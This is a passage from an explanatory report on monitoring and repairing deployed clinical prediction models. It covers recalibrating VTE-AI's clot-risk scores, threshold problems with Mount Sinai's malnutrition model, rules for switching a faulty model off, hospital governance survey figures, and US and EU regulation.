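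Changing a patient's label from emergency to trauma would by itself multiply the predicted odds by 2.9, because the odds ratio, compared with elective admission, is 2.51 for trauma and 0.86 for emergency admission. Such relabeling would also mean that the mix of patients changed less than it seems. To check for it, Vanderbilt could see whether the share of admissions labeled trauma jumped on one date and read some of the charts.

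Relabelling can't explain the extra clots, though, because the clot rate in the two categories combined rose from 9.4 to 14.9 per 1,000. More scanning is not a convincing explanation either. It would find more mild clots and so lower the death rate among patients with a clot, but that rate rose from 17.9% to 22.5%.

The later period, January 2021 to June 2022, includes several waves of COVID-19, which makes clots more likely. The clot rate rose from 4.4% to 7.1% among patients with pneumonia, but it also rose from 0.58% to 0.82% among those without it, so COVID-19 pneumonia is unlikely to be the whole cause. The published data don't show whether doctors gave less heparin. Because the rate rose in so many groups, a general correction seems a reasonable first repair, though not for trauma patients, whose clot rate did not rise.

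### Repairs in order of the data they need

If the data are sound and the model is still wrong, the team has five options. In this table, L is the log-odds that the existing model calculates for a patient:

| Repair | New log-odds | What it corrects | Clots needed for VTE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | a + L | Odds that are all too high or too low by the same factor | About 100 |
| Intercept and slope | a + bL | Also risks that are too extreme or too similar | 100 to 200 |
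| Flexible recalibration | f(L), a curve that never falls | Errors in only one range of scores | Several hundred |
| Refitting | b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₅x₂₅, with new weights | Inputs that have changed meaning | At least 375 |
| Replacement | A new model with new inputs | Inputs that are missing or no longer useful | About 1,200 |

The last two numbers come from applying a rule that Tillman and colleagues used, 15 events for each estimated weight, to the model's 25 variables and to the 82 candidate inputs. The other numbers are rough guides. By the earlier estimates, collecting 375 clots would take about eight months at Vanderbilt and seven years at the three regional hospitals.

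The first three repairs keep patients in the same order of risk, so they can't improve a poor AUROC. Refitting can, but it may also introduce new errors. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a model of complications after lung surgery for Chinese patients. These are some of its weights:

| | Original | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Refitted |
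|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

Changing the slope multiplied every weight by 1.34. Refitting reversed the weight for open surgery, which had raised the predicted odds of a complication by 64% and now lowered them by 60%. Chinese surgeons may choose different patients for open surgery, or the new weight may be mostly due to chance. The gain in AUROC was tiny compared with the width of the AUROC's 95% confidence interval (0.644 to 0.762), so it is little reason to trust the new weights.

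### The intercept step for VTE-AI

Suppose the clot rate rises from 9.0 to 13.8 per 1,000 while the mix of patients stays the same. The correction is the difference between the two rates in log-odds:

old log-odds = ln(0.0090 / 0.9910) = −4.70

new log-odds = ln(0.0138 / 0.9862) = −4.27

a = −4.27 − (−4.70) = 0.43

The software adds 0.43 to every patient's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.54. For a patient with a predicted risk of 2.5%:

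corrected log-odds = ln(0.025 / 0.975) + 0.43 = −3.66 + 0.43 = −3.23

corrected risk = 1 / (1 + e^3.23) = 3.8%

The patient's score crosses the trial's 3.6% threshold, so the doctor gets a prompt. The same happens for every eligible patient who previously scored between about 2.4% and 3.6%.

But the mix of admissions at Vanderbilt changed. With more trauma admissions, VTE-AI's average prediction had already risen to at least about 10.8 per 1,000, so the correction has to cover only the remaining gap to 13.8, which is about 0.25 in log-odds. That raises the patient's predicted risk from 2.5% to 3.2%, still below the threshold.

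If Vanderbilt added 0.43 anyway, it would count the change in admissions twice, and the average prediction would be about 16.5 per 1,000, a fifth too high. The team should therefore calculate the correction by fitting the intercept to the new patients' outcomes and the log-odds the model predicted for them, never from two raw event rates.

### Why a calibration error of 0.003 is not small

Tillman and colleagues recalibrated VTE-AI on the later admissions by correcting both the intercept and the slope, which reduced the average gap from 0.003 to 0.002. Both numbers are close to zero mainly because clots are rare. Giving every patient the old average risk of 0.9% would produce a gap of only about 0.005 in the same data, and VTE-AI's gap before recalibration was more than half that.

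A limit set for a more common outcome would not help, as with the pass marks for a silent trial. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that update themselves when the average gap exceeds 0.03. VTE-AI would not reach that limit even if it predicted zero risk for everyone.

The improvement at Vanderbilt is also uncertain. The published gaps are rounded to three decimals, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.002. The team also fitted the correction and tested it on the same admissions, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

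The remaining gap of 0.002 can't come from predictions being too high or too low on average, because fitting an intercept makes the average prediction equal the observed rate in those admissions. Predictions must still be too high in some ranges of risk and too low in others. Tillman and colleagues report poor calibration at predicted risks of 20% or more, a range that included 441 of the 62,546 later admissions. If the predictions for those patients were wrong by 15 percentage points, they would contribute 0.001, half of the gap. Such errors would hardly affect the prompts, since these patients are far above the threshold. A flexible curve could correct the errors, but Vanderbilt should first check the calibration between 2% and 5%, where an error changes who gets a prompt.

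### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Vergouwe (2017) proposes a closed testing procedure for choosing among these repairs to regression models. The procedure compares a refitted model with the original, then with the intercept-only update, and then with the update of intercept and slope. It stops at the first version that is not significantly worse than the refitted model.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that also works for random forests and other machine-learning models. It weighs the accuracy of each update against its complexity and allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. In simulated data, it generally recommended these updates:

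| What changed | Recommended update |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Mix of patients | None, or modest recalibration |
| Event rate | Intercept only |
| Links between inputs and outcome | Refitting |

The recommended updates were calibrated about as well as more complex ones, or better. But when Davis and colleagues applied the test to two models from the veterans' hospitals, small samples led to updates that later results showed were too simple. A hospital with few clot cases should therefore treat "no update" as a sign of too little evidence rather than proof that its model is sound.

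Other studies also favour small repairs. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting and closed testing never did better than simple recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. Any update was better than none in that study. But in the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the event rate stayed constant, every updating method left the model less well calibrated than not updating. Each update adds some chance error, so updating a model that has not drifted can only make it worse.

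Monitoring can limit the number of updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study by Davis's group of a model for kidney injury after cardiac catheterization. Over six years, the group used monitoring and its test to decide when and how to update the model, retraining it once and recalibrating it twice. The updated model was better calibrated than both the original and a version retrained every year.

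### Mount Sinai's malnutrition model and its thresholds

Recalibration can disrupt alerts if nobody adjusts the threshold. The Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses MUST-Plus, a random forest, to predict which inpatients are malnourished, and dietitians use the scores to decide whom to visit first. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, recalibrated it with patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023:

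| | Original | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | −1.17 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The original scores were far too high. With an intercept of −1.17, a score of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 24%. Correcting the intercept alone removed most of the average gap, and correcting the slope as well removed most of the rest.

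But the share of malnourished patients whom the model flagged fell from 75% to 35%. Recalibration doesn't change the order of patients, so the thresholds are the likely cause. The hospitals had set them between 44% and 58% on the old, inflated scores. Those values correspond to about 18% to 33% on the corrected scale, based on the intercept and slope above. With unchanged thresholds, the model flags only patients whose actual risk is about 50% or higher. Liou and colleagues expect lower thresholds to recover the missed cases, but they did not test this.

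VTE-AI would have the opposite problem, because recalibration would raise its scores and produce more prompts. Vanderbilt chose the 3.6% threshold based on the F1 score it gave on the old scale, so it should choose the threshold again after recalibrating.

At Mount Sinai, the model's original calibration intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men, so it overestimated risk more in women. After recalibration, the intercepts were −0.11 and 0. A single recalibration formula would have left a difference of about 0.6, so the researchers probably fitted a separate one for each sex. Fitting a separate formula for each race would amount to adding race to the model, which is hard to justify without a causal reason.

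### Retrained models with wrong probabilities

Retraining on local patients can repair a model that fails at a new hospital. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) applied a neural network that predicts death in intensive care, trained on Boston data, to patients from Amsterdam, Bern and many American hospitals. In Amsterdam its AUROC was 0.489, no better than chance. Retraining on Amsterdam patients raised it to 0.974.

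That figure is high partly because the test used the last 48 hours of each stay, which made the task easy. The predicted probabilities were still badly wrong. After retraining on each of the four databases, including Boston's, the calibration slopes ranged from 2.78 to 3.53, so the predictions were much too close together. Based on the slope and intercept for Boston, patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 1.4%, and those with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 63%.

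The training method may have contributed. The researchers gave extra weight to the few patients who died, which helps a network separate them from survivors but can distort its probabilities. Their companion model, which predicts discharge within 48 hours, had calibration slopes close to 1 but ranked patients less well.

Pardo and colleagues recommend correcting the model's intercept and slope with 6 to 12 months of local admissions, a method known in machine learning as Platt scaling. They also recommend checking calibration every quarter, repeating the correction if the observed-to-expected ratio leaves the range of 0.8 to 1.25, and retraining only if the model gets worse at ranking patients by risk. They did not test this plan. Using 6 to 12 months of data also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. In a year, the three regional hospitals in the VTE-AI trial might see about 54 clots,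 too few for a precise correction.

Retraining can also fail for a less obvious reason, the network's random starting values. When Pardo and colleagues trained the mortality network from scratch five times on the Boston data, changing only these values, four runs reached an AUROC of about 0.93 and one reached only 0.61. A hospital that retrains automatically could put such a failed model into use unless it tests every new version.

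### When to switch the model off

Sometimes a hospital has to switch off a faulty model before anyone can repair it. In April 2020 the committee that governs AI systems at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, which already ranked patients poorly there. Finlayson and colleagues report that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population and caused spurious alerts, because fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before.

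Recalibration would not have solved Michigan's problem. Lowering the intercept would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered the scores of patients who did have bacterial sepsis. The model's weights were wrong, and fitting new ones requires outcomes from the new kind of patient, which the hospital did not yet have in large numbers. The letter explains why the committee acted, but it doesn't give the number of false alerts or say how patients fared without the model, so readers can't tell whether patients benefited.

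Switching off also has a cost if staff have come to rely on the alerts. Vanderbilt doctors can go back to the Padua score, but only if they know that VTE-AI has stopped. A hospital could set rules like these in advance. The limits are suggestions:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The check for contraindications fails | Stop all prompts at once |
| A major input is missing for most patients, and the repair will take more than a day | Stop the prompts and tell doctors to use the Padua score |
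| The fault affects one ward or hospital | Stop the prompts there only |
| The observed-to-expected ratio is between 0.67 and 1.5, and the cause is known | Keep the model on while the team recalibrates it |
| The cause is still unknown after two weeks | Hide the scores but keep calculating them |

Hiding the scores from clinicians is often better than shutting down the software, because the team can keep logging, see when the fault ends, and collect outcomes that the prompts have not influenced.

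### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Those uninfluenced outcomes are valuable because, as explained earlier, recalibrating on patients whom the prompts have protected can remove their prompts. If the hospital keeps retraining on the latest outcomes, the scores swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a true clot risk of 5%, doctors follow every prompt, and heparin halves the risk:

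| Version | Score | Prompt? | Clots that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | Yes | 2.5% |
| Retrained once | 2.5% | No | 5.0% |
| Retrained twice | 5.0% | Yes | 2.5% |

In practice the swings would be smaller, because doctors ignore some prompts and the training data usually cover several years.

Refitting all the weights can be worse than correcting the intercept, because it concentrates the error on the patients whom the model helps most. If the prompts led doctors to treat every patient who had a central line, and treatment halved those patients' odds of a clot, the odds ratio for a central line would fall from 3.13 to about 1.6. The refitted model would then count a central line as a minor risk.

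The most direct remedy is to show no prompts for a random share of patients, called a holdout group, and update the model with their outcomes. The group must be large enough to keep the model accurate, but enlarging it denies more patients the benefit of prompts. VTE-AI needs a holdout only among patients who would otherwise get a prompt, since the model doesn't change the care of the rest. If Vanderbilt withheld prompts for one in ten of the 150 to 230 eligible admissions a month, and prompts halved the clot rate as Vanderbilt hopes, the holdout would lead to about four to six preventable clots a year.

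The trial's own result offers an alternative that withholds nothing. The team can include the effect of the prompt when it recalibrates:

log-odds = a + bL + c × (1 if the doctor got a prompt, 0 if not)

It fixes c at the trial's estimate, which would be about −0.69 if prompts cut the clot rate from 4.3% to 2.2%. When the software scores a new patient, it sets the last term to zero and so predicts the risk without a prompt. This works only while doctors respond to prompts as they did in the trial. If doctors start to ignore the prompts, the formula will overestimate the risk.

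Guan and colleagues warn that retraining a model on new data may also erase what it learned about uncommon diseases or small groups of patients. In Vanderbilt's later data, patients with oral thrush, one of VTE-AI's inputs, had only about three clots a month. A model refitted on three months of data would therefore base its weight for thrush on about nine clots. Combining old and new data reduces the problem if the team leaves out periods when a data feed was broken.

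After any repair, the team should test the new version on patients whose data was not used in the update, then run it silently beside the old one for a few weeks. They should count the patients who would gain or lose a prompt and read some of their charts. They should also keep the old version installed so they can return to it within minutes if the new one fails.

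## Decide who is responsible and what must be on record

Clalit's laboratory staff switched to the new LDH test kit months before the team that ran the model found out. A hospital can avoid such delays by deciding before launch who watches for each fault, who repairs it and who can switch the model off.

### Who can see and repair each fault

The person who first notices a fault is often unable to repair it:

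| Fault | Who can notice it first | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A result is late, lost or in a new unit | Laboratory staff; the data team, from logged inputs | Laboratory staff or the interface team |
| The query looks for an item code that is no longer in use | The data team | The hospital's EHR staff, the record vendor or the developer |
| An old result keeps the score low | The data team; the clinician, if the screen shows the result's age | The developer, with an age limit; the clinician, with a new test |
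| The software fills an empty field with a misleading value | The data team, if the log marks filled values | The developer |
| An allergy is missing from the record | The clinician, the pharmacist or the patient | The person who learns of it, by adding it to the allergy list |
| Predicted risks don't match local outcomes | The data team | The developer, or local statisticians if the contract lets them recalibrate |
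| Doctors dismiss most prompts | The clinical lead | The clinical lead and the data team together |

Clinicians can't be the only safeguard, because a doctor who gets no alarm has no reason to complain about the model. Noori and colleagues point out that in Bern, clinicians at the bedside could not see that risk scores fell as laboratory results aged.

Among US hospitals with predictive models, 74% held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of a national hospital survey. Two-thirds had a committee for predictive AI, but only 41% named IT staff, who are among the first to see a broken data feed.

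Several reviewers may catch more faults than one. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors all check the same models. Each model also needs one named owner, with a deputy, who can stop the prompts without waiting for a meeting, because a committee that meets monthly can't respond when the contraindication check fails on a Saturday.

### When the vendor keeps the model private

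Vanderbilt developed VTE-AI and runs it in its own EHR, so Vanderbilt can change the model's weights or its rule for empty fields. Many hospitals depend on someone else for such changes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 used models from their EHR developer and 68% used models from other companies. In the 2024 survey, 55% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had models of their own, compared with 23% of independent hospitals.

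A hospital can measure the accuracy of a proprietary model if it stores the scores and the patients' outcomes, as Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. Finding the cause of an error is harder because the hospital may not know which item codes the model reads, how long it keeps using an old result, what it puts in an empty field, or whether the vendor recently changed the weights.

Some of this can be worked out from outside. In a test copy of the EHR, the team can create a patient like the man with the 20-hour-old lactate and score him three times, changing only the lactate:

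1. Lactate 1.2, taken an hour ago.
2. Lactate 1.2, taken 20 hours ago.
3. No lactate on record.

If the second score is lower than the first, the model probably treats an old result as a sign of lower risk. If the third equals the first, the model may replace the missing result with a normal value. The test can't cover every combination of inputs, and the team has to repeat it after each software update.

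Radiology has gone further with this kind of outside monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used a simulation at two British National Health Service sites to test a system that tracks other companies' radiology tools through their inputs, their outputs and how often radiologists agree with them. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a monitor that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector is without access to its internal details. When the detector reported a bleed, adding a warning about uncertainty improved overall performance, even though some warnings were unnecessary. Radiology has an advantage, though, because a radiologist can judge the same scan within minutes, while nobody can tell that quickly whether a predicted 4% risk of a clot was right.

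The hospital should therefore get the missing details before it signs the contract. At a minimum it needs:

- a list of the inputs, with item codes and units
- the maximum age of each value and the rule for empty fields
- notice before any change of version, and a way to return to the old one
- an export of every score with its time and model version
- permission to recalibrate the model, switch it off and publish local results.

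A small hospital has little power to negotiate, so it may do better to ask for these terms together with other hospitals that use the same product.

### How many hospitals check their models

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* analyzed the 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota, whose researchers took part in the study. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system.

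Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked the accuracy of at least a few models on data from their own hospital or health system, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch. The shares for all or most models were lower, at 71%, 57% and 58%. The 2023 figures for all or most models were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, close to those in *Health Affairs*, so practice seems to have improved within a year.

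The stricter count also shows large differences between hospitals:

| In 2024 | Members of a system | Independent | 400 beds or more | Under 100 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 86% | 37% | 96% | 59% |
| Of these, checked accuracy of all or most models | 76% | 41% | 74% | 65% |
| Checked them for bias | 62% | 31% | 61% | 52% |
| Evaluated or monitored them after launch | 62% | 38% | 65% | 53% |

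Belonging to a hospital system matters more than size, probably because a small member hospital can rely on the system's data team. The gap in accuracy checks is also growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals doing these checks rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

Independent hospitals are less likely than system members to use predictive AI, and those that do are less likely to monitor it. As a rough estimate from multiplying the shares in the table, about 23% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI without having monitored most of their models, compared with about 33% of all system members. Better monitoring in large systems would therefore reach more hospitals than a programme aimed only at independent ones.

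These figures probably overstate how much monitoring takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited didn't respond, and a single check after launch counted as "evaluation or monitoring". A hospital could also answer yes based on data from elsewhere in its health system. If Vanderbilt checked VTE-AI only in Nashville, its three regional hospitals could truthfully report that someone had evaluated the model on their system's data, even though nobody had tested it on their own patients.

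Another 18% of hospitals didn't know whether they had monitored their models after launch, and only about 3% said they had monitored none. The survey usually goes to the chief information officer or someone with similar knowledge. If that person doesn't know, the hospital probably has no record that an outsider could find.

A smaller survey, UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), also reports significant gaps in how health systems validate AI and measure its success, but it covers just over two dozen leaders.

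### What monitoring programmes do

Yan and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts of a working programme, at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Every night, software compares the past month's inputs and scores with the development data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is similar to the PSI but stays finite when a category is empty in one of the two periods. For each input, it also calculates the share of values that are missing, the share outside the plausible range and the standard deviation. The team tracks accuracy using the AUROC, the share of events caught and the share of alerts that are right. Dashboards show the results, and the clinical team can set the accuracy below which a model needs adjusting.

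A nightly check of the past month's data can be slow to reveal a sudden failure. If an input is normally missing for 5% of patients and its feed fails completely, the monthly figure rises only to about 8% on the first night and 27% after a week. The last day's data alone would show 100% missing on the first night, so a hospital should check both periods.

The Toronto team caught one of the problems before launch. A model was meant to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant in hospital. While exploring the data, the team realised that every transplant patient had already been on the waiting list, so doctors would learn nothing new from a predicted transplant. The team changed the outcome to be predicted to death or joining the waiting list.

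Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes Vanderbilt's Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System, a dashboard on which staff set limits for accuracy, drift, fairness and how often clinicians respond to alerts. Staff can view current data for a model, such as the one that predicts readmissions. If a measure crosses its limit, they can investigate the cause, update or pause the model, or notify the teams that use it. Peter Embi, who leads the work and co-chairs the medical center's committee on AI, calls the system "clearly at a 1.0 version". The article mentions the VTE-AI trial as part of the same project but gives no example of a fault the dashboard has caught.

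Vanderbilt has made the software open source and formed a group of hospitals to share results. Embi gives the example of a hospital with more Hispanic patients that notices a problem before Vanderbilt does. Small hospitals, which take longest to accumulate enough outcomes, would gain most from such warnings. But the members the article names are large academic systems: Oregon Health & Science University, Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco.

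UCSF also has its own programme, IMPACC, which UCSF's *IMPACC Mission, Values & Commitment* describes as a joint effort of the health system and its clinical informatics division. According to *IMPACC Monitoring*, staff chose the first measures by searching published studies for candidates, then agreeing on a small set that was feasible and covered safety, equity and effects on workflow. They piloted the process on AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations with patients, so the pilot is not yet evidence about risk models.

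*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. For VTE-AI, the integrity check would be whether the morning run finished, the performance check whether predicted and observed clots agree, and the impact check whether doctors act on the prompts and fewer patients develop clots. The children's trial at Vanderbilt would have passed the performance check but failed the impact check.

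A team can miss a problem by choosing the wrong measure. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a readmission model ranked patients reasonably well, but most of those it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. If only one or two of ten alerts are right, staff soon learn to ignore them.

Descriptions of such programmes are much easier to find than evidence that they protect patients. The best-documented results are still those from Bern and Clalit, and neither study measured whether patients did better afterwards.

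### What the rules require

Hospitals do most of this monitoring by choice, because American rules on risk models are aimed mainly at the companies that make them. The European Union will place duties on hospitals too, but not until 2028:

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Does it oblige a hospital to monitor a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decision-support software | Makers of software that counts as a medical device | No |
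| FDA, planned changes to a model | Device makers that choose to file a plan | No |
| US transparency rule for certified record systems | EHR developers | No |
| Joint Commission guidance on AI | Nobody; it is voluntary | No, but it recommends monitoring |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Device makers and the hospitals that use the devices | Yes, for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2028 |

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. The most important one here is that a clinician can review the basis of each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. This review is easier with a published formula, such as VTE-AI's, than with a secret one, provided that the prompt also shows the patient's inputs. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient toward some software that gives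 only a single recommendation.

If a model counts as a device, its maker must investigate complaints and report serious harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but only once someone suspects the device. These reports are therefore unlikely to include a patient for whom the model gave no prompt because it used an old laboratory value.

The FDA also lets a device maker file a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make (such as retraining on new data), how it will test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A hospital's model may therefore change while its name stays the same, so the score log has to include the model version.

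The transparency rule, HTI-1, took effect for predictive models in January 2025. It requires developers of certified record systems to tell users about the predictive models they supply, including what inputs each model uses and how it is tested and maintained. This information would answer several of a hospital's questions about a private model. But in December 2025 the government proposed removing the requirement, so a hospital should check whether it still applies and write the same disclosures into its contract.

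The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance, which hospitals don't have to follow to keep their accreditation, recommends that they set up a governance structure, test AI tools locally, keep monitoring them and report safety problems.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring hospitals that use a high-risk system to follow the maker's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and stop using it and inform the maker if it may be dangerous. Hospitals must also make sure that the input data they control are relevant and representative, which would cover many of the faults in this field. Most diagnostic and treatment software that needs outside certification as a medical device counts as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus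 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### A one-page record

Few rules prescribe what a hospital must document, so it has to set its own standard. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before launch that lists the baseline accuracy, data feeds, alarm limits, responsible people and criteria for withdrawing the model. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* suggests two or three conditions that automatically start a review. Nobody has tested either proposal against a simpler plan, but both would let an outsider compare what the hospital promised with what it did.

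The example below is for an invented regional hospital that uses VTE-AI and admits 300 adults a month. The results and the age limits are also invented:

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Model | VTE-AI, version 1.2, for adult inpatients; prompt above 3.6% |
| Named owner | Dr A, with Dr B as deputy; either can stop the prompts at any hour |
| Input inventory | All 25 variables traced from ward to model on 1 September 2026, each with a named owner |
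| Age limits | Blood tests 72 hours, heart rate 12 hours; the software treats older values as empty |
| Empty fields | C-reactive protein 39, heart rate 85, urea nitrogen 16, chloride 105, sodium 138; a missing diagnosis counts as no; an unanswered heparin question opens a question to the doctor |
| Local results | 45 clots in 30 months, 39 expected, ratio 1.15 (95% interval, 0.86 to 1.55); with two partner hospitals, 135 clots, 121 expected, ratio 1.12 (0.94 to 1.32); scored with the codes available on day 2 |
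| Alarm limits | No scores by 8 am; no central line recorded for three weeks; CUSUM chart above its limit |
| Shutdown rule | Stop all prompts if the contraindication check fails; hide the scores if an alarm is unexplained after two weeks; tell doctors to use the Padua score |
| Alarms and changes | Date, cause, action taken and who approved it |

The alarm for central lines differs from the one suggested for Nashville because the hospital is small. If its patients had lines at Nashville's original rate, only about nine a month would have one, so a control chart with limits of three standard errors could hardly detect a fall. A three-week gap between recorded lines would happen by chance only about once in four years.

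An outsider can test the record in an afternoon. They pick a patient from last month, recalculate the score from the logged inputs, and check that no input was older than its limit allowed. They then choose one alarm and ask to see what the team did about it. Finally, they phone the named owner on a Sunday to check that the owner can be reached and knows how to switch the model off.
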